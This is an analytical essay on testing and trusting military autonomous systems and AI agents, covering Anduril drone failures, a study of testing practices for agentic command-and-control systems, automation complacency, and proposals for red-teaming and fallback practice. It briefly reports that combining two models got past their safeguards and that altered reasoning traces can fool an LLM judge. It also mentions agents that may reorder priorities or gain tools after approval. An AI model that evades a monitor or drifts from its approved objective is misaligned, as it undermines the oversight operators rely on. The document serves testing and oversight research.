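In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported further failures involving Anduril. More than a dozen drone boats using its software had failed in a Navy exercise that May, and sailors had warned of a possible loss of life. The newspaper also reported that a counter-drone test had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and don't point to fundamental flaws in its technology.

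The reply is reasonable up to a point, because a company that pushes its boats until they fail will learn more than one that stages only successes. A boat that stalls in a test area can also reveal a bug without doing much harm. But these failures support confidence only if someone fixes the fault and repeats the test, and the public reports don't show how often that happened. The reply is weaker for the Altius, because soldiers were already using it in a war.

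When one software fault stops a dozen boats, or a dozen identical boats all succeed on one calm day, the outcome should count as closer to one result than to twelve.

### Testing software agents

Agents are harder to test than boats because their behaviour can change between the test and the mission. When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods can support such a promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them:

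| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It puts together new actions as it works |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It decides which sources to consult |
| They know which systems it will connect to | It may gain tools or other agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
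| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities |
| The behaviour of tested parts predicts the whole | Outputs that are valid separately may conflict when combined |
| A person can supervise it | The person may not understand it well enough, or have time to step in |

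In one of their examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classifies both moves as "unit reassignments" and checks only the first would miss the dangerous one.

The 3/n limit relies on the assumption about repeated trials. If testers try one step of an agent's work 300 times without a failure, the limit means that step could still fail up to 1% of the time. For a mission with 20 such steps, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 18%. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but an agent's early mistake can make later ones more likely.

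Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

They conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but that testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. For instance, testers might show that an agent works in one stated role under stated conditions, much as makers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather their cars are designed for. They could measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs that start with the same memory and settings. Software could also check consequential actions against fixed rules and block those that break them.

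The blocking rule is probably the most dependable of these, because testers can check directly whether it stops a forbidden action. Judging whether a plan is sensible is much harder. Developers sometimes use another language model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that changing an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions can raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

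They also recommend giving test evidence an expiry date and monitoring agents in service, so that approval is kept under review. This would suit software that changes, but it would create permanent work for testing offices. The Pentagon's main testing office has just lost about half its civilian posts.

Richard and colleagues chose not to assess whether people can supervise these systems, because that would take experiments with human operators, which the testing documents they reviewed don't cover. They add that nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much until testers have measured the agent's normal behaviour. That limit is defensible for one study, but the Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network rely on commanders making every decision, so the study did not assess the safeguard meant to catch the agents' mistakes.

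The study tested no agents, and its dozen or so interviewees came through the researchers' personal contacts. Classified programmes may also have solved some of the problems. The study is good evidence that the published methods are incomplete, but it can't show how often any particular agent will fail.

### How misplaced confidence builds up

Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose 50 units each use a system 100 times, and it fails once in 1,000 uses. On average, about 45 units will see no failures. Their officers will honestly report a perfect record, and the few who saw a failure may seem careless or unlucky.

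People may also take more risks with a machine they believe is safe. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. It also notes that later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less simple than early studies suggested. A commander could make the same mistake by sending a drone into a town after 50 successful missions over empty fields, which are little evidence of how it will perform in a town.

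Secrecy can hide failures from the people who would learn from them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported that the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) had removed the menu of annual reports from its publications page. As of 27 July 2026, a Department of Defense page listed the reports for every year from 2000 to 2025, so the public can read them. Keeping some results secret is reasonable because a detailed list of flaws would help an enemy. But a failure rate usually reveals much less than a description of how to cause the failure.

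A company may be reluctant to admit how much a system depends on its operators if doing so would hurt sales. Boeing wanted to sell the 737 MAX as an update of an older airliner, so that pilots would need little new training. The MAX's engines made it fly differently, so Boeing added software to make it handle like the older model. On two flights, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, and the crashes killed 346 people. Christianson and colleagues blame misplaced trust in the software, which they attribute partly to the reliability of earlier flight-control systems. The commercial motive seems at least as important, since treating the software as a major change could have required the training that Boeing hoped to avoid.

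Military programmes have similar incentives. Test officials told the US Government Accountability Office that, before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments because they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. An officer who delays a weapon has to answer for the delay immediately, but a hidden flaw may not appear until that officer has moved to another job.

Once a force relies on an automated system, its people may lose the skills they need to notice the system's faults or work without it. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to spot them, and in 22% of those they performed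 without AI afterward. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of that drop, and neither study involved soldiers.

Cost can also leave a military without a fallback. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* questions whether the armed services would pay for separate fleets of digital and older "analog" weapons. It describes an American F-35 whose pilot ejected in 2023 after an electrical fault knocked out the radios, navigation and helmet display. Marine Corps investigators concluded that the jet was still flyable and that its standby instruments had worked, so the case is better evidence that people need practice with fallbacks than that the fallbacks were missing.

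### When distrust costs more

Commanders can also demand too much proof. Suppose a human crew wrongly attacks 2% of the non-targets it meets, while a machine makes no errors in 300 realistic trials. The upper limit on the machine's error rate is then 1%, half the crew's rate. A commander who insists on a limit of 0.1% would have to wait for 3,000 clean trials. During that wait, the crew would probably make at least ten more wrongful attacks than the machine would have for every 1,000 non-targets it met. This argument fails if the trials left out the enemy's best deception, but testers should put the crew through the same deception before comparing the two.

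People can judge machines more harshly than they judge one another. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Christianson and colleagues report that operators give many reasons for distrusting AI. Some of those reasons are probably sound, but a crew that switches off a reliable warning system after one false alarm may lose more than it gains.

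The US Air Force tested automatic systems for pulling F-16s out of a dive from the 1980s but didn't field one until 2014. Cost and technical problems explain part of the delay, but many pilots also disliked letting a computer take the controls. The Air Force has since credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Targeting is a harder case because enemies try to deceive the computer.

The decision not to field the LOCAAS munition after successful tests may have been another case of excessive distrust, or it may have prevented a disaster. Nobody can tell which without trials in places full of civilian vehicles.

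### What would justify more confidence

Attack testing by a team with no stake in the programme would be a good start. The team should have the design documents, months to work and permission to attack the supplier's network. It should report how long it took to get in and how long the operators took to notice, then try again after the repairs. If the team still hasn't got in after six months, the system may still have a flaw, but the force will know that six months of skilled work didn't find one.

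Trials should also include periods without radio links, satellite navigation or distant servers. An opposing team should choose when to cut them, and testers should count both missed and wrongful engagements. Supervisors should take part as well. Quade notes that surveys are often the only way to assess operators' workload and fatigue. Surveys can't show how many wrong proposals operators catch, but testers can measure this by planting errors.

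Published failure rates should include the number of trials, the conditions, and the results of human crews under the same conditions. Cheap weapons make large trials more affordable. At an assumed $1,000 each, 3,000 one-way drones would cost $3 million, while 3,000 missiles at $1 million each would cost $3 billion. If publishing the details would help an enemy, the Pentagon could publish the failure rate and give Congress the rest in secret.

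GAO made 13 recommendations on weapon testing in December 2025, including earlier involvement of testers and continuing input from the people who will use the weapons. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Christianson and colleagues also propose introducing AI gradually, first in training, and monitoring the operators' performance as well as the machine's.

People need regular practice doing the work by hand. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. An army could give its command staff similar practice by switching off their software for a day in every exercise and timing their work. If they need five minutes to arrange an artillery strike with the software and 40 without it, their commander will know how much a failure would slow them down and whether they need more practice.
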